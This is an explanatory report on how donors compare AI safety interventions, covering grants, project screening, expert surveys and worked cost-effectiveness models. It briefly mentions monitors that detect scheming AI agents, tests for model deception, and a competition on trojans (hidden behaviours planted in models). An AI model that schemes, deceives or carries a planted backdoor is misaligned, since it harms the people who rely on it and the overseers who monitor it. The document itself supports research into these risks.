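Funding since then supports his decision to leave technical research to others. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of them, which doesn't suggest a severe shortage of money for good technical proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 more recipients, who share over $5 million. They include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme.

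Some other sums are much smaller. Founders Pledge reports in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* that it directed over $1 million to projects on frontier AI risks. Even if all of it had gone to advocacy, it would have paid for only about seven people for a year at $150,000 each.

Dickens wanted companies' published safety policies to become legally binding, and he cited California's SB 53, then a bill, as something close. He expected its rules to take full effect only in 2030. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Dickens thought such a rule would be easy to advocate but too weak to prevent extinction. He wanted people to draft bills that would be sufficient on their own, and no legislature has passed one. He also thought Congress might become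 friendlier to regulation after the November 2026 elections, which have not yet taken place.

At least some work on the animal projects is under way, and it still needs money. In 2026, Constance Li sought money on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects. The request was to cover computing costs for incubator projects that build concern for nonhuman welfare into AI safety work. Li had co-written the account of an animal-welfare benchmark that Dickens recommended as background.

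Chen writes in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* that most AI safety organisations already have more trouble hiring good people than anything else, and he expects a large increase in funding to make this worse. If he is right, projects that can use ordinary professionals become more attractive. Drafting bills is one of them, because some lawyers specialise in it and, according to Dickens, they need not know or care about AI. A donor can also hire general lobbyists, but someone who understands AI risk well still has to decide what they should ask for.

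It is harder to say whether the report caused any of this. Grantmakers usually announce who received the money but not which reports influenced them, so grants can show that a gap is closing without showing that Dickens helped close it.

### Screening three hundred ideas in a hundred hours

Two years before Dickens's report, another team at Rethink Priorities had searched much more widely and much faster. Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon (2023), in *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, describe how three researchers went through about 300 ideas in about 100 hours and published 20. The five they liked best were:

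- improving information security at leading AI companies
- helping those companies coordinate on safety
- helping researchers move from AI capabilities to AI safety
- building up the field of AI policy
- finding markets for technologies that protect against pandemics.

The team meant to found some of these projects itself. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, the team assesses ideas on potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness and how easy they are to pilot, then looks for founders.

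The researchers used a weighted factor model, which scores each idea on several factors and combines the scores, weighted by each factor's importance. To score potential impact, they asked how much good a project would do if its founders carried it out better than about 90 per cent of founders would, because they expected most of the total benefit to come from a few great successes. A team member said in the comments that this score was "basically just a guess" and that the cost score usually came from a rough proxy. The researchers kept the scores private so that readers would not take a ranked list from a well-known organisation too seriously.

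Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon estimated a 40 per cent chance that they would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work on it, roughly the rate in their previous round. That implies they would drop about 8 of the 20 published ideas. Checking all 20 would have taken 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as the whole screening. For someone about to spend a year on one of these projects, 10 more hours of checking would clearly be worthwhile.

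The screening had two weaknesses that spending more time on each idea would not have fixed. About 40 per cent of the original ideas were about AI and only 15 per cent about biological risks, mainly because the researchers' contacts had more to suggest about AI. The team also did not explicitly ask why nobody had already carried out each idea.

The list also became outdated quickly. Leading AI companies soon announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body for working together on safety. In the comments, a team member said lab coordination was probably less tractable and less neglected than when the team first shared the idea.

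### Betting on unusual ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy with a background in brain-computer interfaces, argued that alignment researchers had explored only a small part of the space of plausible approaches and might have settled on ones that are better only than similar ones. If so, trying a varied set of neglected approaches, even if most fail, would explore more of that space than further work on the popular ones.

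In an invented example, if each of 20 approaches has a 2 per cent chance of producing an important result, and the chances are independent, there is about a 33 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The chance is lower if the approaches share an assumption, because they will then tend to fail together. The argument for variety also holds only if early tests take few resources and the company can tell soon enough which approaches to drop.

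The company published ten ideas and invited others to submit more. Three of the ten use brain-computer interfaces, for example to train AI systems on signals from people's brains, and two more draw on neuroscience, including a plan to copy the mechanisms behind human empathy. This focus is unsurprising because the company chose ideas it thought it could help with. It suggested that the empathy idea is neglected because alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and may wrongly assume that the approach requires AI to resemble a human brain. Unlike a bare claim of neglect, this explanation gives other people something to check.

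### Maps of the field and a live database

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by Arb Research is the most thorough overview of technical work in the field. It covers about 70 research agendas and links to about 800 papers, posts and other pages. For each agenda, it describes a theory of change and, where possible, names researchers, critics and funders. It also estimates how many people work on some of the agendas, which helps show how crowded they are. For "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by correcting their outputs, the estimate is more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense".

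The review is a poor guide to neglectedness on its own. The team spent about two hours on each entry and did not compile funding figures. They mostly found work that people can already write papers about, so an agenda that looks empty may have people working on it who haven't published yet. The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the team looked harder. The review excludes policy and strategy, while Dickens set technical research aside. The two lists were made in different ways, and a donor who combined them would have no common measure of how many people or dollars each option has.

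The live database of interventions that Lloyd proposed in 2026 would help fill this gap. He suggested that AI could do most of the collecting and sorting. Arb Research had mixed results when it tried something similar. Its software collected over 3,000 links and language models sorted them, but the process missed things systematically and the team ended up checking the links by hand. The models were also poor at revising the list of agendas. They have improved since, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide a researcher's work among agendas when it serves three at once.

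Lloyd worried that a public database might help people working against AI safety. Requiring users to log in might reduce the danger, but he thought it would be tricky and might defeat the purpose. He also pointed out that interventions interact, so ranking them one at a time can mislead. This problem affects every list in this section, and a database of hours would not record the interactions. For example, better interpretability might help researchers design safety tests, and the tests might show where interpretability is most needed. A loud public campaign for a pause might make policymakers defensive and hinder quiet work inside institutions, or it might make moderate regulation look more reasonable.

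### Where the searches agree and where they clash

Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon, AE Studio, and Dickens all concluded that political work deserved more attention. Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon thought the policy community and its supply of talent were less developed than those in research. AE Studio proposed lobbying governments to fund alignment research. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because they read the same forums and Rethink Priorities employed or commissioned the people behind two of the three searches.

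They also disagree about what political work to do, and in one case about whether it helps at all. Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon put building the field of AI policy among their five best ideas, and wanted programmes that prepare people for jobs in government. Dickens thought a general increase in government expertise about AI would be harmful on balance. He feared that the experts would often come from AI companies, and that officials who learned how powerful AI could become would want to build it first. The disagreement is a little narrower than it looks, because the Rethink Priorities team wanted its recruits to have the right knowledge and context, and Dickens objected mainly to expertise without concern for extinction.

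Some grantmakers list projects without formally comparing them. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* relies on one grantmaker's intuition. He has no spreadsheet estimating how many basis points of risk each project would remove, and would not trust one. His suggestions include a research organisation for technical AI governance, which might also run a three-to-six-month fellowship. The list can still help a founder by showing what at least one grantmaker would like to see, but a reader who disagrees with it has little to examine except his track record.

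### What do the expert surveys add?

Surveys replace one searcher's judgement with that of many people. Three of them cover different parts of the field.

| Survey | Respondents | Options | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) | 107 of the 229 people invited | 53 intermediate goals | How they would feel about funding going to each goal |
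| Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) | 76 | 27 measures | Whether each measure would reduce risks effectively and was technically feasible |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025) | 53 | 105 research areas | How important and how tractable each area was |

The clearest favourites came from Uuk and colleagues' survey of experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. More than 60 per cent of respondents agreed with three measures in each of the four risk areas covered: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. Where agreement was just above 60 per cent, nearly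 two in five respondents were neutral, unsure or opposed.

In the 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the highest-rated areas included tests for deception and tests for whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The survey covered 105 research areas, about twice the number of respondents, and nobody knows all of them well, so small differences in rank probably mean little.

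The Rethink Priorities survey came closest to a donor's decision because it was about funding. But Rethink Priorities invited people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the long-run future. These people largely read the same arguments as the searchers. Their support for a goal is a useful check on one person's eccentricities, but it can't reveal an error the whole community shares.

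None of the three surveys ranked interventions, meaning specific things that someone could fund. Outside audits, for example, were rated highly, but a company has to accept them or a law has to require them. A donor who wants more audits could fund lobbying, auditor training or the drafting of technical standards, and these might differ greatly in what they achieve per dollar. A research area is easier to fund directly, but one area contains both excellent and useless projects.

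Ratings of importance and tractability also leave out cost and the amount of work already under way. Suppose experts give research area A five out of five for importance and four for tractability, and give area B four and three. Multiplying the scores puts A ahead by 20 to 12. But if the next project in A costs $50 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 basis point, while the next one in B costs $1 million and lowers it by 0.1 basis points, the project in B reduces risk five times as much per dollar. The experts' ratings could be accurate and still rank the two projects in the wrong order for a funder comparing risk reduction per dollar.

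A five-point scale also compresses large differences. If one area is a hundred times as important as another, respondents can at most score them five and one, and many will give a five and a three. Multiplying or averaging such scores assumes that the size of each step is known. Experiments in which researchers give relative values avoid this problem, because a researcher can answer that one thing is worth a hundred of another. The private scores behind Rethink Priorities' list of 20 projects did include cost, but they too relied on a guess about impact.

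An average rating can hide disagreement that a donor would want to know about. A measure averages three if every expert rates it three, but also if half rate it five and half rate it one. Further research may not change much when the experts agree, but when they are split, a donor could learn a lot by finding out why, particularly if the two halves turn out to expect different timelines.

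## How is a quantitative model of an intervention built?

Anyone who builds a quantitative model of an intervention has to show how she reached her result, whereas an expert can rate a research area four out of five for tractability without explaining the score. The modeller first chooses which decision the model should inform and what unit to measure results in. She then writes out the theory of change, puts a number on each link and subtracts what would have happened anyway. Finally, she replaces the single numbers with ranges, combines the ranges by simulation, identifies which assumptions most affect the result and compares the result with the alternative.

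This example uses made-up figures to show the method. A donor has $1 million and two options. Option A is to fund a team that would draft AI legislation. Option B is to fund ten researcher-years of alignment research at $100,000 each, for example five researchers for two years.

### Choosing the decision and the unit

The donor wants to know what one more $1 million would achieve in each option, so her model has to estimate marginal effects. Averages are simpler to collect, so it is easy to use them instead. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen divided the viewing time of YouTube channels about AI safety by what the channels had cost to get an average, and they acknowledge that a donor probably wants the marginal figure. They counted creators' unpaid time as a cost at a market rate, since the creators could have been doing something else,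 and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

The most ambitious unit is basis points of risk reduced per million dollars. It puts laws, research and videos on one scale, but using it requires estimating every causal step between the intervention and the catastrophe. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere finds this enticing but very speculative, and rates it only as a "maybe". He recommends estimating proxy metrics, which are countable intermediate outputs that stand in for risk reduction, such as research papers adjusted for quality.

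Two proxies show what this involves. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make models withstand deliberately misleading inputs. Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's year counts as ten, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth. The total for one participant is a sum over the rest of a career:

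research years = seniority × ability × sum over years of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

Abramovitch and Chen's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The audience factor is 1 for an average person and higher for people with more influence. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video conveys an important point compared with a minute of a reference channel. The message factor runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video's message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

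| Unit | What people can count | What they have to judge | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis points of risk per $1 million | Costs | Nearly every link in the chain | Harms other than the chosen catastrophe |
| Research years per $1 million | Participants and hours | Weights for seniority, ability and topic | Work other than research, such as drafting a law |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views and watching time | Weights for audience, fidelity and message | Whether viewers do anything afterwards |

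The last column shows why the unit should match the decision. Research years work for choosing between two workshops, but not for comparing A with B, because a team of drafters produces none. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* similarly calls viewing time the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. The donor in the example therefore has to use basis points, even though they require the most guesswork.

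### From a theory of change to numbers

The next step is to write down how the money is supposed to reduce the risk. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's work, a reader named Lucia suggested doing this for videos. Money and time go into making a video, the video reaches people, some of them engage with it, and this hopefully lowers the risk from AI. Viewing time is an early link in this chain, and the later links still need numbers.

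For option A, a legislature has to be ready to act, the team has to change the text of the bill, and the law has to make a catastrophe less likely. For option B, the researchers have to find a useful method, AI companies have to adopt it, and the method has to work. Suppose the donor puts these values on the links:

| Link | Option A: drafting team | Option B: ten research years |
|---|---|---|
| The opportunity arises | 20% chance of a legislative window | 5% chance per research year of a useful method |
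| Somebody uses the work | 10% chance that the team changes the text | 20% chance that companies adopt the method |
| Effect if it is used | Cuts the risk by 0.5% of its size | Cuts the risk by 0.2% of its size |
| Risk of catastrophe to begin with | 10% | 10% |

The effects are relative. A cut of 0.5 per cent in a 10 per cent risk lowers it to 9.95 per cent, which is 5 basis points. The donor then multiplies down each column:

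A: 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.00001, or 0.1 basis points

B: 10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.00002, or 0.2 basis points

Option B looks twice as good. Since both options cost $1 million, these are also the figures per million dollars.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier links having held. For example, the 10 per cent is the team's chance of changing the text if a window opens. If windows tend to open after a frightening incident, when legislators welcome outside help, that chance could be much higher than in an ordinary year.

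The first factor in B is the expected number of useful methods. A 5 per cent chance in each of ten years gives 0.5. The chance of finding at least one is lower, at 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), because the expected number counts every method in outcomes that produce two or more. If methods after the first would add nothing, B is worth 0.16 basis points and its lead shrinks.

Leaving out a link makes an option look better than it is. If the 0.5 per cent cut assumes that companies obey the law, and there is only a 50 per cent chance that they will, A is worth 0.05 basis points. A model can also undervalue an option by leaving out a pathway. If the drafters might also teach legislative staff something useful, the modeller would add the value of that second chain to the first.

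Option B also implies a rate for converting research years into basis points. Ten research years give 0.2 basis points, so one gives 0.02. The donor could use this rate to compare a training programme, measured in research years, with the drafting team. But the rate depends on all the guesses about discovery, adoption and effect that people avoid when they count only research years.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

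To estimate counterfactual impact, the modeller does the calculation twice, with the intervention and without it. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. With the programme, each researcher has a 1 per cent chance of spending a 60-year career on a relevant topic, an average of 0.6 research years per researcher. Without it, none of them works on a relevant topic.

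benefit = 100 × (0.6 − 0) = 60 research years

cost-effectiveness = 60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 research years per $1 million

If the participants would have averaged 0.5 relevant years anyway, the benefit would be only 10 research years and the cost-effectiveness would fall to 100. When participants would do almost as much relevant research without the programme as with it, a small error in the estimate for those without it has a large effect on the result. The center estimated its programmes' influence on research topics by asking practitioners, and admits that this method is not robust. It suggests comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of similar people who did not take part.

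The links in A and B must already include this subtraction. "The team changes the text" should mean that the bill ends up with a clause it would otherwise lack. In research, someone else would often have found the same method later, in which case B's only benefit is having the method during the years in between.

Counterfactual estimates can also count the same impact more than once. Suppose a law that lowers the risk by 3 basis points needs a drafter, a lobbyist and a technical adviser, and would fail without any one of them. Each can correctly claim a counterfactual impact of 3 basis points, so the claims add up to 9. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, would give each of them 1 basis point. Sempere suggests approximating this by reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people the result needs. That is sensible when a funder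 adds up the effects of many grants. But if the lobbyist and the adviser are already at work and will stay, a donor who pays for the missing drafter lowers the risk by the full 3 basis points. The modeller should therefore state whose contributions she takes as given.

### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Nobody knows the exact chance of a legislative window, so a donor can express her estimate as a probability distribution. If she thinks the chance is about as likely to be above 20 per cent as below it, and is probably between 7 and 60 per cent, she can use a distribution with a median of 20 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from a third of the median to three times the median.

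A common shape is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve. It suits someone who thinks in multiples, since an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Vivarium Research suggests in its documentation on simulation models that a lognormal may be appropriate for any positive quantity without an upper limit. Probabilities cannot exceed 100 per cent, but with a lognormal, about one draw in 125 would put the chance of a window above that. Sempere avoids this by using a beta distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. In the example, the error is small and the lognormal makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

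Choosing a lognormal also tacitly assumes that neither option can do harm, because a lognormal is never negative. Suppose the donor sees a 10 per cent chance that the law would raise the risk by as much as she had hoped it would lower it. She then has to multiply A's expected value by 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

Most ranges in AI safety models come from somebody's judgement. Sempere suggests that modellers can rely less on one person by using a Delphi procedure, in which participants write down estimates with reasons, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), written for pollution studies, accepts expert judgement but warns that readers may mistake it for hard data if the analyst doesn't label it.

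The EPA also separates uncertainty from variability. The participants in a training programme vary, and with 100 of them much of that variation averages out, but uncertainty about how good the average participant is remains, however many there are. A modeller who is uncertain about the average but draws a separate value for each participant will get a range that is much too narrow.

### Multiplying the ranges

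Multiplying all the best cases together, and then all the worst cases, gives too wide a range. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) calls this approach quite incorrect. For option A, which has three uncertain inputs, it would give a range from a twenty-seventh of the median to 27 times the median. But if the inputs are independent, there is only one chance in 8,000 that all three lie above the top of their 90 per cent intervals.

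Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem by drawing values at random. In one draw, the chance of a window might be 32 per cent, the chance of changing the text 6 per cent and the relative cut 0.9 per cent, which makes A worth 0.17 basis points. In the same draw, B might be worth 0.14. The computer repeats this thousands of times. To get a 90 per cent interval from 10,000 draws, the modeller sorts the results and removes the lowest 500 and the highest 500. The EPA advises running more draws than seem necessary and checking that the results, especially the extreme ones, stay stable.

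If the inputs are independent lognormals, the answer also has an exact formula, so a reader can check it with a calculator. The 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. In this example, the three inputs of each option vary threefold either way, and the 10 per cent risk stays fixed.

standard deviation of one input's logarithm = ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668

standard deviation of the product's logarithm = 0.668 × √3 = 1.157

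range of the product either way = e^(1.645 × 1.157) = 6.7 times

mean ÷ median = e^(1.157² ÷ 2) = 1.95

| Basis points for $1 million | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 90% interval | 0.015 to 0.67 | 0.03 to 1.3 |

The result spans a factor of 6.7 either way, which is wider than any of its inputs (a factor of 3) but narrower than the factor of 27 that comes from multiplying their extremes. Sempere remarks that multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one, but here the result is narrower only in that second sense.

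The means are nearly twice the medians because a product can exceed its median by far more than it can fall below it. A donor who wants to reduce risk the most in expectation should use the mean. She also has to know whether her first numbers were medians or means. If her 20 per cent probability of a window already took all her doubts into account, it is a mean, and so are the others. The expected values are then the original 0.1 and 0.2, and entering the numbers as medians inflates the estimates for both options.

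Averaging dollars per basis point instead of basis points per dollar causes another error. A's expected reduction of 0.195 basis points per $1 million corresponds to about $5.1 million per basis point. But if the modeller computes dollars per basis point in each draw and averages the results, she gets $19.5 million, because the cost per basis point is enormous in draws where A achieves almost nothing. The gap is far larger in Sempere's benchmark for technical safety research, where averaging dollars per basis point gives about $94 billion and averaging basis points per dollar gives the equivalent of about $7 million per basis point. For a donor with a fixed budget, basis points per dollar is the right quantity to average.

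The probability that B beats A depends on their ratio. The ratio has a median of 2 and depends on six uncertain inputs.

standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm = 1.157 × √2 = 1.636

distance from a tie = ln 2 ÷ 1.636 = 0.42 standard deviations

On a normal curve, this gives a probability of about 66 per cent. The donor should still choose B if nothing else distinguishes the two, but she will be wrong about one time in three. If B's median were a hundred times A's, the probability would be 99.8 per cent and the single numbers would have been enough. For this reason, the EPA recommends starting with a simple calculation and adding detail only where it could change the decision. If the donor were picking the best of fifty rough estimates, the top estimate would also tend to be too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse.

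### Finding out which inputs matter

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Modellers often confuse the two. The usual measure of sensitivity to an input is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value.

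In the example, all three inputs of option A have the same spread, so each accounts for a third of the variance of the result's logarithm. Suppose the donor is much less sure how much a good law would reduce the risk, and lets that input range tenfold either way instead of threefold. That input then accounts for 69 per cent of the variance, and the other two for about 16 per cent each. If she can investigate only one thing, she should find out how much such laws reduce the risk before she looks into the legislative calendar.

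The same change also puts A ahead of B in expected value. A's median is still 0.1 basis points, but its mean rises from 0.20 to 0.42, slightly above B's 0.39. B is still more likely to be the better option, with a probability of 63 per cent. A's mean rises because the donor's wider range includes a small chance of a very large effect, even though she has learned nothing in A's favour and is only admitting to knowing less about it. When the widest input decides a ranking, the donor needs good reasons for the upper end of its range.

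Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that analysts often test sensitivity by changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values. This method never tests what happens when two inputs are wrong at once. They calculate that with ten inputs it leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the space of possible combinations unexplored. This does little harm in a pure chain of multiplications like A, because the logarithms of the inputs add up. It can mislead badly in a model with thresholds, for example if a law has no effect unless the regulator also has enough staff. Varying all the inputs together, as a simulation does anyway, avoids this problem and shows which ones the result varies with most.

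A model also makes it possible to put a value on further research. If the donor could learn the true worth of both original options before choosing, she would sometimes switch to A, and her expected reduction would rise from 0.39 to 0.48 basis points. Spending another $220,000 on B would produce the same gain. A study of the two options could be worth at most that much to her, since no real study would remove all the doubt.

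### Shared factors and correlated inputs

Both options reduce the same 10 per cent risk. If the true figure is 1 per cent, A is worth 0.01 basis points and B 0.02. If it is 50 per cent, they are worth 0.5 and 1. B's estimate is always twice A's, because the shared risk cancels when the donor divides one by the other. She can therefore be more confident in the ranking than in either absolute figure. If she thinks the risk could be anywhere from 2 to 50 per cent, the range for each option widens from a factor of 6.7 either way to a factor of 12, but the probability that B beats A stays at 66 per cent.

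In the Center for AI Safety's models, discounting future research and adjusting for productivity and for people leaving the field reduced the estimates for three events by about fourteenfold each, so their ranking stayed the same. The center expects the discount rate to matter more when comparing programmes for professionals with programmes for students, whose research comes years later.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which develops estimation software, gives a more extreme example. The value of $1 to an average person might be anywhere from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and the value of $5 anywhere from 0.005 to 500. Someone who treats the two ranges as independent will conclude that $1 has a one in three chance of being worth more than $5. In fact, $5 is worth nearly five times as much as $1 to anyone. QURI proposes that modellers record ratios between pairs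 of options instead of converting everything into one unit. Two people who disagree about whether nuclear risk matters more than climate change may still agree on which of two climate projects is better.

Cancellation doesn't tell the donor whether either option is worth $1 million, so she still needs an absolute figure if she might spend the money on global health. It also works only if the factor is the same for both options. Suppose the law could take effect in two years and the research method in five, and 3 of the 10 percentage points of risk fall between those dates. Then the research method, B, can affect only 7 points, and its effect drops to 0.14 basis points. The donor also has to know whether the work helps or harms. If somebody believes that the whole category of work does harm, the ratio of 2 means that B does twice as much harm.

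Inputs can also be linked without being identical. Links within one option instead widen its range. If public alarm about AI makes a legislative window, a receptive sponsor and a strong law all more likely, A's three inputs will tend to be high or low together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, A's range grows from a factor of 6.7 either way to a factor of nearly 15, and its mean rises from 0.20 to 0.38 basis points. Links between the options make the comparison more certain. If the relative cuts in A and B rise and fall together, because both depend on how preventable the catastrophe is, the probability that B is better rises from 66 to 70 per cent.

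Data on correlations like these is rare. The EPA advises trying several assumptions and reporting how much the result changes. It helps to look for a belief that affects several inputs, such as a view on timelines or the difficulty of alignment, and run the model once for each version of that belief.

### Squiggle, Guesstimate and other tools

A few lines of code can run such a simulation, but several tools make it easier. Ozzie Gooen built Guesstimate, which QURI now runs. It is an online spreadsheet in which any cell can hold a distribution instead of a number. A user types a range, and the software treats its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Guesstimate's documentation suggests sketching models there first, and recommends Crystal Ball, which works within Excel, for more rigorous analysis.

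Squiggle is a free programming language for the same purpose, which QURI describes as "Guesstimate as a programming language". Option A takes five lines:

```
window = 0.067 to 0.6
text = 0.033 to 0.3
cut = 0.00167 to 0.015
risk = 0.10
basisPoints = window * text * cut * risk * 10000
```

Each "to" creates a lognormal distribution from its 5th and 95th percentiles. A commenter on *What is estimational programming?* objected that this special case doesn't help a user who has the 10th percentile or wants a different shape. It is still the most common case in the example, and users can easily overlook that it rules out negative values.

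*New probabilistic simulation tool* describes Dagger, which can build a simulation from an existing spreadsheet. Its makers converted a GiveWell sheet of more than 100 rows by adding a column that gives the shape of each distribution. Dagger also graphs which cells depend on which and calculates each input's share of the variance. This helps with large models, where readers can easily lose track of how a number is used.

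These tools make it easy to try other values, but none of them will detect a missing link in the model or an input that somebody made up with little thought.

### What a reader needs to check a model

The EPA's rule is that a report should contain enough for someone else to reproduce the result independently. For a model of an AI safety intervention, a reader needs:

- the decision, the unit and whether the figures are marginal or average
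- every formula, with its terms defined
- the range and shape of each input, where it came from and which inputs are guesses
- what the modeller thinks would have happened without the intervention
- which inputs she treated as linked, and how the result changes if they are not
- the sensitivity analysis, including the inputs that made no difference
- the answer from single numbers, to compare with the simulated one
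- the software, the number of draws and the random seed, which lets others repeat exactly the same draws
- a copy that the reader can edit.

Readers need to be able to find a model's assumptions in its published code. One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* searched the published files for an assumption that some students had ten times the average ability. Every ability setting he found was 1, so he had to ask where the ten came from.

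Readers should also compare the width of the ranges with the evidence behind them. Saltelli and colleagues report the economist Edward Leamer's worry that honest ranges may produce a result too wide to please whoever asked for it, and that modellers may then adjust the inputs until the answer looks better. The best protection is an editable copy, because a sceptic can enter her own ranges or work backwards to the value that would change the decision. For example, the chance of a legislative window would have to be 40 per cent instead of 20 for A to match B. Someone who follows the legislature closely may have a view on that chance even if she has none on basis points.

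## What do models of training programmes, events and videos estimate?

Several people have modelled AI safety courses, conference events and YouTube videos. Their models estimate only research years or viewing time, and the results depend on weights chosen by judgement. Changing a weight can move a project from the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

### Research years per million dollars

The Center for AI Safety commissioned an early and unusually complete set of such models to help it choose between "field-building" programmes, which try to bring more people into safety research. It published the models in July 2023. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, equal to a year of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness.

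Three of the programmes were for people already doing research. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition about trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. The other two were a social and a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Four more were for students:

- the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for secondary-school pupils that came with a scholarship
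- a summer course on machine-learning safety for undergraduates
- an intensive student group at a top university
- stipends for undergraduates doing safety research.

As baselines, the center estimated what a donor would get by paying a talented scientist to study trojans for one year, or a talented doctoral student to study them for five.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
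|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
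| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

In the model, one scientist produces 84 research years in a single year because of two assumptions. The donor finds someone ten times as able as the average researcher, and trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Together these give 100 research years, which a discount for work done later in the year and a small adjustment for productivity reduce to 84. The doctoral student scores far lower, mainly because a student's hour counts as a tenth of a scientist's.

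Atlas came last because of its high cost per participant. The center had not discussed its inputs with Atlas's main organisers because they were too busy, and says it leaned towards optimism where it was unsure. The center also counted only technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims. The summer course did badly because it barely changed what participants would later work on.

The Center for AI Safety had an interest in some of these results, since it ran the summer course and gave awards at the workshop. It says that most of the assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and that it then adjusted them for consistency.

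Two further estimates are for programmes that nobody had run. One is a workshop identical to the real one except for $75,000 less prize money. It would cost $35,000 and produce 250 research years. The last $75,000 of the real workshop's budget therefore bought only 110 research years, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The lower figure is the relevant one for a donor deciding whether to enlarge a prize fund.

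The other is a prize for work on AI systems that don't seek power, which the center calls "power aversion". It has the same design as the Trojan Detection Challenge but $15,000 less prize money. The center nevertheless expects it to produce 490 research years, compared with 26 for the Trojan challenge. Most of that difference comes from a judgement that power aversion is ten times as relevant as trojans. Someone who thinks the two topics are equally relevant has no reason to expect the new prize to do much better than the old one.

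### Is a $5,200 social worth 150 research years?

The social came first mainly because it was cheap. The Center for AI Safety estimates that it cost about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge. The guests were already at NeurIPS, so nobody had to pay to bring them together. Many were professors, and in the model a professor's hour is worth ten of a scientist's.

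Multiplying four numbers roughly reproduces the estimate of 150. About 310 people attend, counting anyone who stays for more than five minutes. The social raises the relevance of their later research by about 0.05, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Because the model discounts research by 20 per cent for each year of delay, a whole career starting now is worth about 4.5 years of research done today. The average guest counts as about 2.2 scientists, because professors raise the average.

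310 × 0.05 × 4.5 × 2.2 ≈ 150 research years

This is about half a research year per guest, which surprised a reader who went through the code. An average gain of 0.05 is equivalent to one guest in 200 dropping a topic with no relevance to safety and spending the rest of their career on one that is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Among 310 guests, that would be one or two people.

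One or two converts isn't absurd, but the center did not check whether there were any, and people who moved into safety research after the social might have done so without it. Still, the estimate could be far too high and the social would match the baseline. To equal the funded scientist's 170 research years per $1 million, a $5,200 event needs to produce only about 0.9 research years, so one convert per hundred socials would be enough.

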